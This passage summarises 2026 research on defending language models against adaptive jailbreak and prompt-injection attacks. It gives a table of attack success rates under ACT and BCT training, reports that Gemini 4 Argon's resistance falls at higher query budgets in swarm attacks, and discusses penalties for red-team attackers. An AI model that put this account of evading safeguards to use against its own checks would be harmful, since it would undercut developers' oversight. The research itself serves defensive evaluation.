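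A good result against familiar attacks may be weak evidence of how a defense will handle new ones. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests two ways of training a model to treat a disguised harmful request like a plain one. ACT works on the model's internal processing, and BCT works on its answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the harmful requests were new but the disguises came from a fixed set.

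| Model | No extra training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% |

Most of these improvements are large, though neither method was better for every model. But the attacker in this test doesn't respond to the defence. The same study also sets up a stricter test, which trains a new attacker from scratch against each defended model and then gives it harmful requests it didn't see in training. The attacker is then like someone who can take their time studying a released model.

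Attackers that adapt still break the best current models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the most robust model and the strongest attacker. Against its own attacks, it resisted 87 per cent when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66 per cent at the largest budget tested. A tight limit on attempts during testing would therefore again hide much of the risk. The attackers also did better when they could apply lessons from one target to the next. People remain effective too. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, with $20,000 in prizes, human attackers defeated all 40 challenges.

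None of the training studies appears to vary the attacking model's penalty for attempting an attack. A developer could easily do so, for example by subtracting a small amount from the model's score for each attempt. The missed-flaw calculation suggests that this would be harmful, because the attacker would stop pursuing flaws that a determined outsider might find. Penalizing only attacks that closely resemble earlier ones might be more useful, since it would discourage repetition without penalizing new ideas.
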